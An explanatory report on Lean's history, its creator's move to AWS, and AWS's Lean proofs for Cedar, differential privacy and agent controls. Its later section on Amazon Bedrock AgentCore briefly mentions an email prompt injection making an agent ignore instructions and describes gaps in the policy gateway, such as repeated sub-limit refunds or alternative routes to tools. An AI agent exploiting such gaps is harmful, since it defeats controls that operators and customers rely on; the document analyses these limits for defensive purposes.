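# AWS and the Lean theorem prover: Leonardo de Moura and the Lean ecosystem

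## Lean's creator joins AWS and a nonprofit takes on its development (2013 to 2023)

Lean is an open-source programming language and proof assistant. People or programs write mathematical statements and proofs in it, and the computer checks the proofs step by step. Mathematicians use it to check theorems, and engineers use it to prove that programs behave as intended. Computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013 and has worked for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, since April 2023. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), a nonprofit he co-founded in July 2023, employs the team that develops Lean, which is not an Amazon product.

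### How Lean checks a proof

Anyone who wants Lean to check a proof must first write the statement in Lean's own language. Below is a complete theorem with its proof, a shortened form of the example that opens the chapter on tactics in Lean's tutorial:

```
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hq
  exact hp
```

The first line is the statement. In it, `p` and `q` stand for any two propositions, `hp` is an assumed proof of `p`, and `hq` is an assumed proof of `q`. The claim, `q ∧ p`, comes after the last single colon and means that `q` and `p` both hold. Lean displays this claim as a goal, with the assumptions listed above it.

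The other three lines are tactics, commands that transform the current goal into simpler goals. The tactic `apply And.intro` uses the rule that "A and B" follows from a proof of A and a proof of B, so it replaces the original goal with two, `q` and then `p`. The line `exact hq` closes the first goal by supplying the assumption that matches it, and `exact hp` closes the second.

While the tactics run, Lean assembles a proof term, the complete record of the proof. Here it is short:

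```
fun p q hp hq => ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The term is a function that takes two propositions and a proof of each, and returns a pair containing the proof of `q` followed by the proof of `p`. Lean treats every proposition as a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof of the proposition is a term of that type. Checking a proof therefore amounts to type checking, as described in Lean's chapter on propositions and proofs. A compiler does the same sort of check when it rejects code that multiplies a number by a word. If the entries were swapped to `⟨hp, hq⟩`, the term would have the type `p ∧ q` instead of `q ∧ p`, and Lean would reject it.

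Lean's kernel makes this final check and, according to Lean's language reference, does nothing else. The rest of the system (the editor support, the tactics, the search procedures) is far larger and certainly contains bugs, but those bugs do not threaten the result. A faulty tactic can fail to find a proof, or it can build a bad term, which the kernel then rejects. *The Making of Lean* (de Moura, 2025), a slide deck on the project's history, shows `grind`, a tactic added in 2025, proving an algebraic fact in milliseconds with a proof term of more than 20,000 parts. Nobody would read such a term, and few people could vouch for the code that produced it, but neither is necessary because the kernel checks the whole term regardless of where it came from.

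Computer scientists call this property the de Bruijn criterion. However complicated the search for a proof, the system must produce a proof term in a small language that a small program can check. The guide *What is the kernel?* explains that Lean can export its proof terms, and that the kernel's logic is compact enough for outsiders to write an external checker, a separate program that rechecks the exported proofs. In *Lean 4*, de Moura (2024) told a verification conference that such checkers existed in Haskell, Scala, Rust and Lean itself. They are a safeguard against errors in the kernel, where people found bugs in 2026.

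Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes a statement, but it cannot check whether the statement is the one its author intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives the example of a two-line definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem and that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and zero cubed plus zero cubed equals zero cubed. Lean would not accept a proof of it, but a subtler mistake could produce a statement that is true and provable but not what the author meant.

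The other limit concerns compiled programs. To accept a theorem about a program written in Lean, one has to trust only the kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that one must also trust the compiler to conclude that the compiled program behaves the same way on a real machine.

### Z3 and the case for a different kind of tool

Before Lean, de Moura was known for Z3, a widely used SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver. An SMT solver automatically determines whether a logical formula can be satisfied. It would prove the theorem above without any tactics. The user would enter three conditions, that `p` holds, that `q` holds and that `q ∧ p` does not, and the solver would find that no assignment of true and false meets all three. Since there is no counterexample, the theorem holds.

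Program verification with a solver follows the same pattern on a larger scale. Engineers annotate code with the conditions it should meet, a tool converts the annotations into formulas, and the solver looks for values that violate the conditions. The approach is attractive because nobody has to write a proof. Z3 is the solver behind SAGE, a Microsoft tool that found thousands of bugs, and behind several verification languages.

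De Moura is the main architect of both Lean and Z3, one of the best solvers, so he criticizes solvers from experience. He says they are unstable, produce opaque proofs and have trouble with scale. In a June 2025 talk, *Lean* (de Moura, 2025), he illustrated the instability with whole-program verification, where a minor edit to the code could break a proof that the solver had managed before. A Lean proof takes more work to produce, but it leaves behind a term that anyone can store and recheck.

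Automation has always been part of Lean's goal, which its official history describes as combining the trust that a small kernel provides with the convenience of tools like SMT solvers. `grind` borrows its design from those solvers, which also remain in use themselves. Amazon proves critical code correct with Verus, a verifier for the Rust programming language that relies on the solver Z3. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) lists key components of the Nitro Isolation Engine among the code verified this way.

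### From a research project to Lean 4

The first commit to the Lean repository dates from July 2013, according to Lean FRO's timeline, but de Moura says he started coding that autumn with Soonho Kong, then a doctoral student. When the philosopher and logician Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University asked him about the name, de Moura replied that he wanted something smaller and simpler than Z3. He also persuaded Microsoft to make the software open source, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, a guest post by the mathematician Thomas Hales on Terence Tao's blog (Hales, 2026). This allowed de Moura to keep working on the same code when he left the company ten years later.

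Lean 0.1 came out on 16 June 2014. Reviewers rejected the first paper about Lean, and one asked why anybody needed another proof assistant. In the early years, de Moura discarded and rebuilt the system more than once.

Lean 3, released in January 2017, was the version mathematicians took up. That July, Mario Carneiro, a graduate student of Avigad's, and Johannes Hölzl took parts of Lean's core library and started a separate one, Mathlib, the community's shared library of formalized mathematics. Later proofs can use any theorem in Mathlib, so each contribution makes the next one easier. The library passed a million lines under Lean 3. Hales reports that by October 2026 it held 2.5 million lines and nearly 300,000 theorems, from more than 700 contributors.

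Relations between de Moura and Lean's users were tense when Mathlib separated from Lean, and by his own account he made peace with the community only in 2022. He was the only person working on Lean full time and could not keep up with users' requests. His slides record threats to fork the code and some bitter language on his side. Relations were still tense in 2018, when he and Sebastian Ullrich, a student who had been contributing since 2015, began Lean 4, and de Moura made the repository private. They aimed to write the new version in Lean itself. The previous version was written in C++, which limited how far users could extend it.

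Lean 4 first compiled its own code in October 2020, and the official release followed on 8 September 2023, with about 90 percent of the implementation written in Lean. It could not read Lean 3 files, so volunteers, with help from the developers, had to port all of Mathlib. They finished in July 2023.

Lean's best-known success of those years came from outside Microsoft. In late 2020 Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, asked the community to check one of his proofs because he had "some small lingering doubts" about it. A team led by Johan Commelin confirmed the crucial lemma by May 2021, with minor corrections, and finished checking the proof in July 2022. The team also simplified the argument, though they didn't fully understand all of it.

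### The move to Amazon

Despite its success, Lean was not secure at Microsoft, where it was a research project and not a product. In early 2022 de Moura obtained three positions for Lean, including one for Ullrich. An economic downturn followed, and attention moved to large language models after OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to Microsoft's leadership in August 2022. Microsoft cancelled Ullrich's position. By early 2023, according to de Moura, it was unclear whether anyone would pay to maintain Lean.

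On 9 April 2023, de Moura announced on the Lean community's chat server that he was leaving Microsoft Research after 17 years and would join the Automated Reasoning Group at AWS the next day (de Moura, 2023, *Moving to AWS*). He wrote, "I will continue leading the Lean project from there." He also expected to find new applications for Lean at AWS, but said he would need a few months to settle in.

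The group uses mathematical logic to prove that AWS systems behave correctly, whereas ordinary testing can only sample their behaviour. All Things Distributed's *Curious about automated reasoning* (2022) mentions, among other practical uses, detecting misconfigurations that could expose customer data. Much of this work runs on solvers. One of them, cvc5, is used for about a billion checks a day across AWS, according to Amazon's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*.

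De Moura joined an organization that already valued proof but did much of its work with the kind of tool whose limits had led him to start Lean. Kong, his first collaborator, also worked at AWS, and the two promoted Lean inside the company by talking to potential users and setting up weekly meetings. Their first customer was Emina Torlak, who had used Lean 3, and the first success was the verification of Cedar, AWS's language for authorization rules.

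### A nonprofit with a time limit

AWS had its own uses for Lean, but hiring de Moura did not settle who would maintain it for everyone else. Work on a solution had begun in autumn 2021, when the nonprofit incubator Convergent Research approached de Moura and Ullrich about turning Lean into a focused research organization, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

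A focused research organization, or FRO, is a nonprofit that runs like a startup for a fixed period to build one piece of public scientific infrastructure. According to Convergent Research's *About FROs*, an FRO usually has 10 to 30 or more staff, an initial grant of $20 million to $50 million, and a life of three to seven years. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, a 2025 essay by Convergent's founders, Marblestone and Gamick, explains that universities seldom supply the engineering teams such tools need, and that investors have little reason to pay for something everyone may use. Lean fitted this description well. By 2023 its users wanted a dependable product with documentation and regular releases, and researchers can publish few papers from that kind of work.

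De Moura and Ullrich founded the Lean FRO in July 2023, with Convergent as its parent organization. Its launch statement of 25 July, *Mission* (2023), named scalability, usability and proof automation as the problems to address and set a five-year mission to make Lean self-sustaining. In a talk that year, *The Lean Focused Research Organization*, Ullrich listed more modest first tasks, including fixing confusing error messages and setting up a monthly release schedule.

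The first funders were Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin. The Simons gift was $5 million, well below what Convergent describes as a normal starting grant, and the FRO has kept raising money since. After its five years, the FRO plans to disband and hand over its work to a permanent nonprofit foundation, modeled on those behind Linux and Rust.

AWS employees held a minority of the seats on both of the FRO's boards from early on. De Moura's 2024 slides and an older Lean FRO page list the same members. De Moura was the only AWS employee among the three directors, alongside Avigad and Adam Marblestone of Convergent. The five members of the strategic advisory board were de Moura and Simone Severini of AWS, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, Lars Bergstrom of Google, and Corinna Calhoun of the FRO.

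AWS employs de Moura, who serves as the nonprofit's chief architect "in his spare time", as he puts it in *About Me*. The FRO's staff handles day-to-day development, with 19 people by December 2025 and Ullrich as head of engineering. Amazon therefore has no formal control over Lean, but it pays the salary of the person with the most say over Lean's design, which gives it a closer connection to the project than an ordinary corporate user has.

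De Moura has since risen at AWS. On 1 August 2026 he signed a blog post about a kernel bug, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), as Senior Principal Applied Scientist. By 15 October he was signing as Distinguished Scientist, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). An interviewer that month introduced him as a vice president as well, in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026). Both signatures also give his unchanged title at the Lean FRO, chief architect and co-founder.

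## Verifying the Cedar authorization language in Lean (2023 to 2026)

Cedar is a language for authorization rules, which determine what each user of an application may do. Developers often write such rules directly into a program's code, where one missing "not" can expose someone's data. With Cedar, they write the rules as policies separate from the code. The application sends each request to Cedar's engine, which decides whether to allow it. AWS has released Cedar as open source and uses it in Amazon Verified Permissions and AWS Verified Access.

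Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, introduce the language with a made-up to-do list application called TinyTodo. Here are two of its policies:

```
permit (principal, action, resource)
when { resource is List && resource.owner == principal };

forbid (principal in Team::"interns",
        action == Action::"CreateList",
        resource == Application::"TinyTodo");
```

The principal is the user making the request, and the resource is whatever that user wants to act on. The first policy allows users to do anything with lists they own, and the second prevents interns from creating lists.

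Cedar has three core components. The evaluator determines whether a request satisfies a given policy. The authorizer combines the results and allows the request if it satisfies at least one `permit` policy and no `forbid` policy. For example, if one policy permits everyone to create a list and another forbids interns from doing so, an intern cannot create one. The validator checks policies against a schema, which describes the application's data, before they are used. It catches errors such as `resource.pwner` for `resource.owner`. The authorizer ignores any policy that produces an error, so a mistake in a `forbid` policy could allow requests that the policy was meant to block.

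### From Dafny to Lean

AWS first modeled Cedar in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification. Dafny passes its proof obligations to Z3, the solver de Moura built before Lean. This worked well for simple properties. In the slides for Hietala (2023), *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language*, the Dafny proof that `forbid` overrides `permit` is an empty pair of braces, because Z3 proved the property without hints.

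The validator was harder. AWS wanted to prove that a policy the validator accepts can never cause a type error, which is a claim about every possible policy. According to Cedar's 2023 proposal to change tools, a proof of this kind has to be highly detailed to survive later changes, and an interactive prover suits such proofs better. Shah's *A Lean Formalization of Cedar* reports that small edits to the program, or minor updates to Dafny or Z3, made verification in Dafny time out. De Moura complained of the same instability in solvers.

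The Cedar team opened the proposal on 12 October 2023, accepted it within two weeks and deprecated the Dafny version in March 2024. According to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, the team chose Lean because its programs run fast, it has extensive libraries, and only its small kernel has to be trusted. Shah measured over 3,300 microseconds per test with the Dafny model, which ran as Java, and 4 or 5 microseconds with the Lean model. Proof-checking time fell from 519 seconds to 185.

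In exchange, the proofs became longer, because someone has to write out in Lean the steps that Z3 had found automatically. The validator's proofs grew from 3,110 lines to 4,686, even though the team also simplified its type system during the port.

### Proofs about the model, tests of the product

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes AWS's method, which the company calls verification-guided development. Engineers write a formal model of each core component in Lean and prove theorems about it. The model is a short description of what the component should do, and it can also run as a program. Separately, they write the production version in Rust, with the optimizations and error messages that customers need. They then use differential random testing, running both versions on millions of random inputs and treating any disagreement as a bug.

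Some parts of Cedar, such as the parser, have no Lean model. For these, the team uses property-based testing, which checks on random inputs that the Rust code has a general property, such as that printing a policy and parsing the result gives back the same policy. According to AWS, the team releases a new version of Cedar only when its model, proofs and differential tests are up to date.

The model of the authorizer is short enough to read in full. It collects the satisfied `forbid` policies in a list called `forbids` and the satisfied `permit` policies in a list called `permits`, and then applies this rule:

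```
if forbids.isEmpty && !permits.isEmpty
then allow
else deny
```

The symbol `&&` means "and", and `!` means "not". The first theorem about the authorizer is that a satisfied `forbid` policy always leads to a denial. With shorter names and without the declarations of its variables, the version in Disselkoen and colleagues looks like this:

```
theorem forbid_trumps_permit :
    (∃ p ∈ policies, p.effect = forbid ∧ satisfied p req entities) →
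    (isAuthorized req entities policies).decision = deny := by
  intro h
  unfold isAuthorized
  simp [forbids_not_empty h]
```

The theorem is that if some policy `p` in the set is a `forbid` policy and the request satisfies it, then the decision is `deny`. The tactic `intro h` assumes the premise and names it `h`. `unfold isAuthorized` replaces the authorizer's name with its definition, so the rule above appears in the goal. The last line uses an earlier theorem that the list `forbids` is not empty if the request satisfies a `forbid` policy. The condition after `if` is therefore false, whatever `permits` contains, and `simp` simplifies the expression to `deny`.

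One theorem is not enough to specify the right behavior. Amazon Science's *How we built Cedar with automated reasoning and differential testing* describes a faulty authorizer that denies a request if `forbids` is not empty and allows it otherwise. It satisfies the theorem above but allows requests that no policy permits. Trying to prove that every allowed request satisfies some `permit` policy reveals the mistake, because the proof fails.

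The team proved that property of the real model too, along with its mirror image, that the authorizer denies any request that satisfies no `permit` policy. It also proved that:

- the order of the policies, and any duplicates among them, make no difference to the decision;
- the shortcut that picks out only the policies relevant to a request gives the same decision as the full set;
- evaluating a policy that the validator has accepted never produces a type error;
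- every function in the model terminates.

The validator theorem took by far the most work, 18 person-days according to AWS, and accounts for most of the proof code. The table gives Disselkoen and colleagues' count of the lines in each part of Cedar as of early 2024.

| Component | Lean model | Lean proofs | Production Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom sets and maps | 244 | 681 | none |
| Parser | none | none | 4,114 |
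| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

The Rust code is more than nine times as long as the Lean model, or about seven times as long without its parser. (AWS's blog post gives a higher Rust total, 24,915 lines, because it includes tests.) Lean takes about three minutes to check all the proofs and compile the model. In testing, the median time per input was 6 microseconds for the Lean authorizer and 10 for the Rust authorizer, while the blog post gives means of 5 and 7. The model is therefore fast enough to run alongside the production code in millions of tests.

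Other programs have since rechecked the proofs. Lean's *Test "cedar"* page compares proof checkers on an export of the whole Cedar development. Of the 36 entries, 23 accepted the export, including Lean's official checker. The others crashed, ran out of time or otherwise failed to accept it.

### Why AWS did not prove the Rust code correct

AWS could have avoided the second implementation by writing all of Cedar in Lean, proving the optimized version equivalent to the model, and deploying the C code that Lean's compiler generates. Disselkoen and colleagues rejected this option because few developers know Lean and it lacks many libraries available in mainstream languages. Engineers would also have had to trace failures through machine-generated C. Since C does not protect against memory errors, a bug in Lean's compiler could have created a security hole.

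They also considered proving the Rust code correct directly, but judged in 2024 that the tools were not ready because they could not handle much of Rust's standard library, supported only some styles of code and sometimes failed to scale. Developers would have had to rewrite code into awkward forms at each release to keep the proofs working. Amazon has since used one of the tools they named, Verus, on critical code, so this judgment may no longer hold.

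*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes another AWS authorization engine, developed over four years, with proofs that the production code matches the specification. For Cedar, AWS accepted weaker assurance in return for ordinary Rust code that is easier to maintain.

### The bugs AWS found, and the ones it missed

Cedar's main input generator for differential testing creates a schema first, then data that fits it, and then policies and requests about that data. If it generated policies, users and requests independently, they would seldom refer to one another, and most tests would exercise only the error handling. Even with this approach, 35.5 percent of the conditions it produced in a typical run were just `true` or `false`. The team added another generator, for which the figure was 9.7 percent. Each test target runs for six hours a day, and in 2023 the targets together ran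 about 100 million tests a night.

By early 2024 the team had found 4 bugs while writing the model and proofs, all in the validator, and 21 by testing. Of those 21, 10 came from comparing the Rust code with the model and 11 from property-based tests, mostly of the parser. Several disagreements between the code and the model concerned internet addresses. In one case, the Rust code accepted addresses containing octal numbers and the model did not. In another, the model was wrong because it rejected a valid address. Testing also raised a design question about string length, which one version counted in bytes and the other in characters. The team dropped the feature because it would have confused users. By November 2024 the totals had risen to 6 bugs from failed proofs and 26 from testing, according to Torlak's *Cedar* (2024).

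Not all of these bugs can be credited to Lean. *How We Built Cedar* describes only the Lean model, but Amazon Science reported in 2023 that the Dafny model had exposed a fault in an outside package for internet addresses. Hietala's slides from the same year list a validator that failed to terminate on some inputs, which appears to be the bug that the 2024 paper attributes to Lean's termination proofs. Shah's poster lists 4 bugs from proofs and 25 from testing for the Dafny period, though the 25 may be a mistake, since it is the sum of the paper's 21 and 4. None of these sources divides the bugs between the two models, so the counts are evidence for the method but little evidence about whether Lean finds more bugs than Dafny.

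The team also published a list of nine bugs that testing missed, which is the best evidence of what the method can fail to catch. The theorems are about the Lean model and apply to the Rust code only to the extent that the two agree, which AWS has tested but not proved. One of the nine bugs was in the Rust evaluator's `in` operator, which the policy about interns relies on. The random tests never generated an input that triggered this bug. Such an error can make the production code fail to apply a `forbid` policy even though the theorem about `forbid` policies still holds for the model.

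*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) makes the same criticism from outside, describing Cedar's link between specification and code as "sampled by tests". The paper's system generates its enforcement code from the specification and proves that the two correspond, but it supports a narrower policy language.

Other faults have appeared in software around the engine. In July 2026 OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) reported a high-severity flaw in CedarJava, which lets Java programs call the Rust engine. Under some circumstances, passing data from one language to the other could turn an ordinary record into an entity, the kind of object Cedar uses to represent users and resources. A month later OSV's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026) described a flaw in Cedar's add-on for the web framework Express, and advised developers not to rely on the add-on alone where actions with different permission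 levels have overlapping web paths. The Lean theorems do not cover either component.

### Proving facts about a customer's policies

A correct authorization engine will still enforce a mistaken policy, and according to Cedar's security documentation, users are responsible for writing policies correctly. AWS designed the language so that software could help them check their policies. Cedar has no general loops, and its symbolic compiler can translate any policy that passes validation into a formula for an SMT solver. Users can then query the solver about all possible requests at once.

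AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, which announces an open-source toolkit built on this compiler, gives an example from a photo-sharing application. A single policy lets users view their own photos and any public image. A developer splits it into three simpler policies, one of which forbids access to private photos. The tool reports that the new set, which looks equivalent, allows less than the original because owners can no longer see their own private photos. After the developer turns the prohibition into an exception to the rule about public images, the tool confirms that the revised set allows exactly the same requests as the original policy.

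An answer like this can be trusted only if the translation behind it is correct. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) presents a framework in Lean for proving such analyses correct. The simplest example is an analysis that checks whether a policy denies every request. Torlak applies it to a policy that lets all users of a learning website take courses in the category "CS" whose level is "100".

The symbolic compiler first produces a formula that is true when the policy allows the request, which requires that the course be in CS and that its level be "100". Because categories can contain other categories, a second component adds that CS cannot contain itself and that any course in CS is also in every category that contains CS. If the solver finds that nothing satisfies all of these conditions, the policy denies every request. Here the solver finds a solution, a course called "Lean 101" that belongs to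 CS and to a larger category, "All".

This solution is not yet a valid Cedar example because the category "All" contains itself. This can happen because the added facts cover only the entities that the policy can reach. Rules covering every possible entity could make the solver time out. The last component repairs the solution by removing the containers of all entities that the policy cannot reach, then reduces the solver's infinite tables to finite data. The result is a concrete request that the policy allows, in which a user called Alice asks to take Lean 101.

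Torlak proved two theorems about this analysis, soundness and completeness. Soundness means that if the analysis reports that the policies deny everything, the authorizer denies every valid request. Completeness means that any counterexample the analysis reports is a valid request that the authorizer allows. Zelkova, an older AWS tool for a simpler policy language, is sound but not complete, and its translation has no such formal proof.

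Both theorems depend on the symbolic compiler being correct. Torlak first tried to prove this in Dafny, for part of the language, and ended up with about 8,000 lines that were fragile and that she could not reuse. In Lean she split the claim in two. Let *e* be an expression in a policy, *S* a symbolic environment containing unknowns, and *I* the solver's assignment of values to those unknowns. The first property is that one can fill in the values before or after compiling:

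I(compile(e, S)) = compile(e, I(S))

The second is that once there are no unknowns left, compiling an expression gives the same answer as Cedar's evaluator:

compile(e, I(S)) = evaluate(e, I(S))

Together, the two properties imply that I(compile(e, S)) = evaluate(e, I(S)), so the formula and the policy always agree. Using them, the final proof took four lines, and the supporting results could be reused for the other components.

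Torlak then used the framework to model five analyses from an AWS service and prove them correct, including one that checks whether two sets of policies are equivalent. This took one working day, with less than an hour for the models and seven hours for the proofs, but it relied on a framework that had taken 663 person-hours and nearly 22,000 lines of proof to build. Cedar's public documentation now has soundness and completeness theorems for eleven kinds of query.

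The earlier work also helped when Cedar changed. Updating the framework to support tags took four days, and a developer new to Lean added support for dates and times in eight. A third feature took a few minutes because the existing code nearly covered it.

In a trial on eight example applications published by Cedar's developers, the median query took under 20 milliseconds to generate and under 40 to solve. The tool found likely mistakes in three of the eight, where one policy made another redundant or kept it from having any effect. The applications were small, with at most 15 policies each, so the trial does not measure how common such mistakes are among customers.

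Developers ported the framework and the analyses to Rust for the production service, and they test the Rust version daily against the Lean original. The proofs connect the analysis to the Lean model of the authorizer, but only testing connects that model to the Rust engine. The proofs alone therefore do not establish the claim in *Introducing Cedar Analysis* that results "exactly match" how policies behave in production.

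Both theorems also assume that the SMT solver is correct. Torlak marks the solver as trusted, along with the 566 lines of Lean that model it. If the solver wrongly found that a formula had no solution, the service would report to a customer that a policy denies every request when it does not.

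## Lean in other AWS systems and Amazon's donation to the nonprofit (2025 and 2026)

After Cedar, AWS used Lean for privacy software, a compiler, a database protocol and controls on AI agents. In July 2026, Amazon made the largest donation in the Lean FRO's history. The systems differ a good deal in how much the Lean proofs cover and how much of the work outsiders can inspect.

### Differential privacy in AWS Clean Rooms

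AWS Clean Rooms lets companies analyze their combined data without showing each other the underlying records. Removing names from such data does not protect the people in it, because birth date, gender and postal code together identify 87 percent of the US population. Exact totals can also leak information, because anyone who knows about everybody else in a database can work out the last person's record from a precise count.

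Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on these leaks. The software adds random noise to each answer, so that any given result would have been almost as likely without any one person's record. De Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, present SampCert, a Lean library that contains the exact definition. Let M be the randomized procedure that answers a question, D and D′ any two databases that differ by one row, and S any set of possible answers. M is ε-differentially private if

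Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Suppose a database is used to count people with a certain genetic mutation, and the true count is 100 with Alice's record and 99 without it. The procedure adds a random whole number z from the discrete Laplace distribution, in which the probability of z is proportional to exp(−ε|z|). It publishes 103 if z is 3 with Alice's record or 4 without it, so that result is exp(ε) times as likely with her record as without it. No published number gives a larger ratio, because the two true counts are only one apart. If ε is 0.1, the ratio is about 1.105, and the result reveals very little about Alice.

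The guarantee holds only if the noise follows the intended distribution. Earlier software generated the noise with floating-point numbers, a computer's approximations of decimals, and researchers found that attackers could exploit the rounding errors. SampCert uses whole numbers and exact fractions instead.

Its samplers, the programs that generate the noise, are built from four operations that return a value, run one step after another, draw a random byte and repeat a loop. Loops are the hardest to reason about because the number of passes isn't known in advance. One loop repeats a trial that succeeds with probability *t* until the first failure, then returns the number of trials. It should return *n* with probability (1 − *t*) × *t*^(*n*−1). De Medeiros and colleagues proved that the probability of returning *n* equals this value when the loop is limited to *n* + 1 passes, and that allowing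 more passes does not change it. The Laplace sampler uses this loop for the size of the noise and a coin toss for the sign. It rejects "minus zero" and tries again because zero would otherwise come up too often.

The library has more than 12,000 lines of proof. It also covers Gaussian noise, whose privacy proof needed a result from Fourier analysis that was already in Mathlib. The team proved that two Laplace algorithms produce exactly the same distribution, so the software can switch to whichever is faster for a given setting without risk to privacy.

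SampCert also contains complete queries with privacy proofs, such as a histogram, but at the time of the paper AWS had deployed only the samplers. Its existing query code was part of a highly optimized database and was harder to replace. The proofs therefore cover how the software draws noise, but not the production code that computes the true count and the amount of noise it needs. If that code set the noise level too low, a correct sampler would still produce too little noise.

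In its July 2026 announcement of the donation, Amazon credits SampCert with "mathematical guarantees that differential-privacy protections in AWS Clean Rooms are sound", which is more than the paper supports. Lean FRO's *About* more accurately calls SampCert a library of verified "primitives".

To deploy the samplers, the team translated them from Lean into Dafny and then into Python. Nobody proved this translation correct, though the team ran a statistical test on the output. The Lean code and proofs are public on GitHub.

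### Chips, a database and generated code

Amazon gives far less detail about its other uses of Lean. It says that AWS Neuron, which compiles programs for Amazon's AI chips, has correctness proofs in Lean. Such proofs would normally show that the compiled program computes the same thing as the original, but Amazon does not state the theorems or say how much of the compiler they cover.

In the announcement, Amazon also credits one scientist with using a language model and Lean to prove the correctness of the segment repair protocol in Amazon Aurora, a cloud database. Amazon calls this the most important distributed protocol for preventing data loss and says the proof took "a fraction of the time" that manual work would have needed.

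Computer Weekly asked de Moura for figures for *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, but he gave none for Aurora. He replied that exhaustively testing a complex protocol could take longer than the sun will last, and that verifying one without AI could take ten times as much effort as writing it. Amazon does not state whether the proof covers only the protocol's design or also the code that implements it.

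Byron Cook, the founder of AWS's Automated Reasoning Group, described Strata to Computer Weekly as a Lean framework, still under construction, for defining what programs in various languages mean. AWS intends to use it to verify code that AI agents write and run on their own.

Lean is one of several proof tools at AWS. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes an engine, written in Dafny, that controls access to more than 200 AWS services and handles a billion requests a second. A compiler built by AWS translates the Dafny code into Java. AWS has used Isabelle/HOL (another proof assistant) and Verus for the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines separate. It uses the solver cvc5 for many of its routine checks.

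### What a proof can guarantee about an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as a program that issues refunds. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, includes a feature called Policy that limits what they may do. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, developers write these limits as policies in Cedar. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each request before the tool runs and blocks any request that no policy permits. The check runs outside the agent's code, so a malicious email that makes the model ignore its instructions cannot turn the check off.

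AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool. Only a user called John may process refunds, and each refund may be "$500 or less". In shortened form, the policy is:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when {
  principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

The model supplies the amount, but the username comes from John's login, which the model cannot alter. The safety of this arrangement depends on whether Cedar applies the policy correctly, whether the policy expresses what its author meant, and whether an agent that obeys it can still do harm.

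Lean helps show that Cedar applies the policy correctly. AWS's proofs and tests of Cedar are strong evidence that the gateway will allow John a $499 refund and refuse him a $501 refund.

However, the policy in AWS's documentation has `<` where it needs `<=`, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows. No theorem about Cedar could reveal this mistake, because Cedar would be applying the policy exactly as written.

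AgentCore also runs Cedar Analysis on policies to find logical errors. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a policy that never allows anything because it requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once. The analysis also catches policies that allow everything and policies that cancel each other out. These checks would not catch a limit that is off by one cent. Comparing the policy with a corrected version would reveal the difference, but someone would first have to write that version.

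Even with a corrected policy, the agent could still do harm. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a policy can use the caller's identity and the inputs to the current request. It has no record of earlier requests, so unless the refund tool keeps its own count, John's agent could issue a hundred refunds of $499. The policy above also would not stop the agent from refunding the wrong customer or giving a customer false information in a chat. The gateway checks only the requests that pass through it, and a developer might give the agent another route to the refund system.

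Amazon's proofs concern the correctness of the policy language, as the company says in the body of its announcement. They do not establish that AI agents "will behave safely", although Amazon claims in the subtitle that Lean makes it possible to "mathematically prove" this. Cook told Computer Weekly that the scariest failures occur when an agent is "technically authorised to do something its designers never intended", and that formal verification eliminates this risk. It can do so only if the designers have correctly stated what they intended.

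*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this goes wrong when AI writes the policies, which AgentCore also allows. Its system, AutoCedar, breaks a set of English requirements into small conditions, and a person or a language model approves each one. From these it calculates a target made up of requests the policy must allow and limits it must not exceed. A model then writes a policy, and Cedar's symbolic compiler checks it against the target. If the policy fails, the model receives feedback on whether to tighten or loosen it, usually with a sample request that the policy gets wrong.

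The researchers tried this on 200 cases with known correct policies. AutoCedar produced an equivalent policy in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs did not finish. The other 19 produced policies that passed every check but were wrong because the targets were wrong. In 17 of these, the target required the policy to allow requests that the correct policy denies.

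About one in ten of the policies that passed formal checks did not match the requirements, usually because they allowed too much. The rate could be higher in practice, since the test requirements were more explicit than real documents. On another 221 tasks, the researchers supplied the targets, and AutoCedar always found a policy that met them. Most of the remaining errors came from the targets, which were harder to get right than the policies written to meet them.

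Vatsa and colleagues point out that AgentCore checks for general faults, not against a target drawn from each requirement. Such a target would have exposed the $500 mistake if the reviewer had approved a condition with `<=`.

### De Moura's case for proving AI-written code

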